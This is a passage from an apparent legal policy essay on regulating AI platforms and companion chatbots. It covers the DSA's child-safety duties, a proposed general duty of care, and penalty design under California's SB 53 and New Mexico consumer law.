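Virkkunen's principle that platforms must enforce their own terms creates the same temptation to promise less. Meta could delete the minimum age from its terms, but this would do it little good in the EU because the DSA would still require it to assess and reduce the risks to children. The nudification ban and the law of public nuisance also apply to a developer that has promised nothing. Minimum duties like these are the best answer to the objection because a company can't avoid them by staying silent.

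Fraser and colleagues would go further and impose a general, open-ended duty of care on companies that provide companion chatbots. They argue that existing rules focus on particular harms or detailed procedures, and do too little about the power these companies have over users who are emotionally attached to the chatbots. Companies would find it hard to comply creatively with such a duty because it would contain few precise words to exploit. But the rule-of-law objection to broad tests in tax law would apply here too.

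Courts and legislators could also make honest promises less risky. They could penalise a company heavily for a statement it knew to be false, and lightly or not at all for missing a specific safety target if it measured the miss and reported it promptly. California's SB 53 has a version of this in its exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New Mexico's consumer law works less well here because it multiplies a penalty by the number of violations. A developer that made the same precise safety claim to millions of users could face a far larger maximum penalty than one that made it once.
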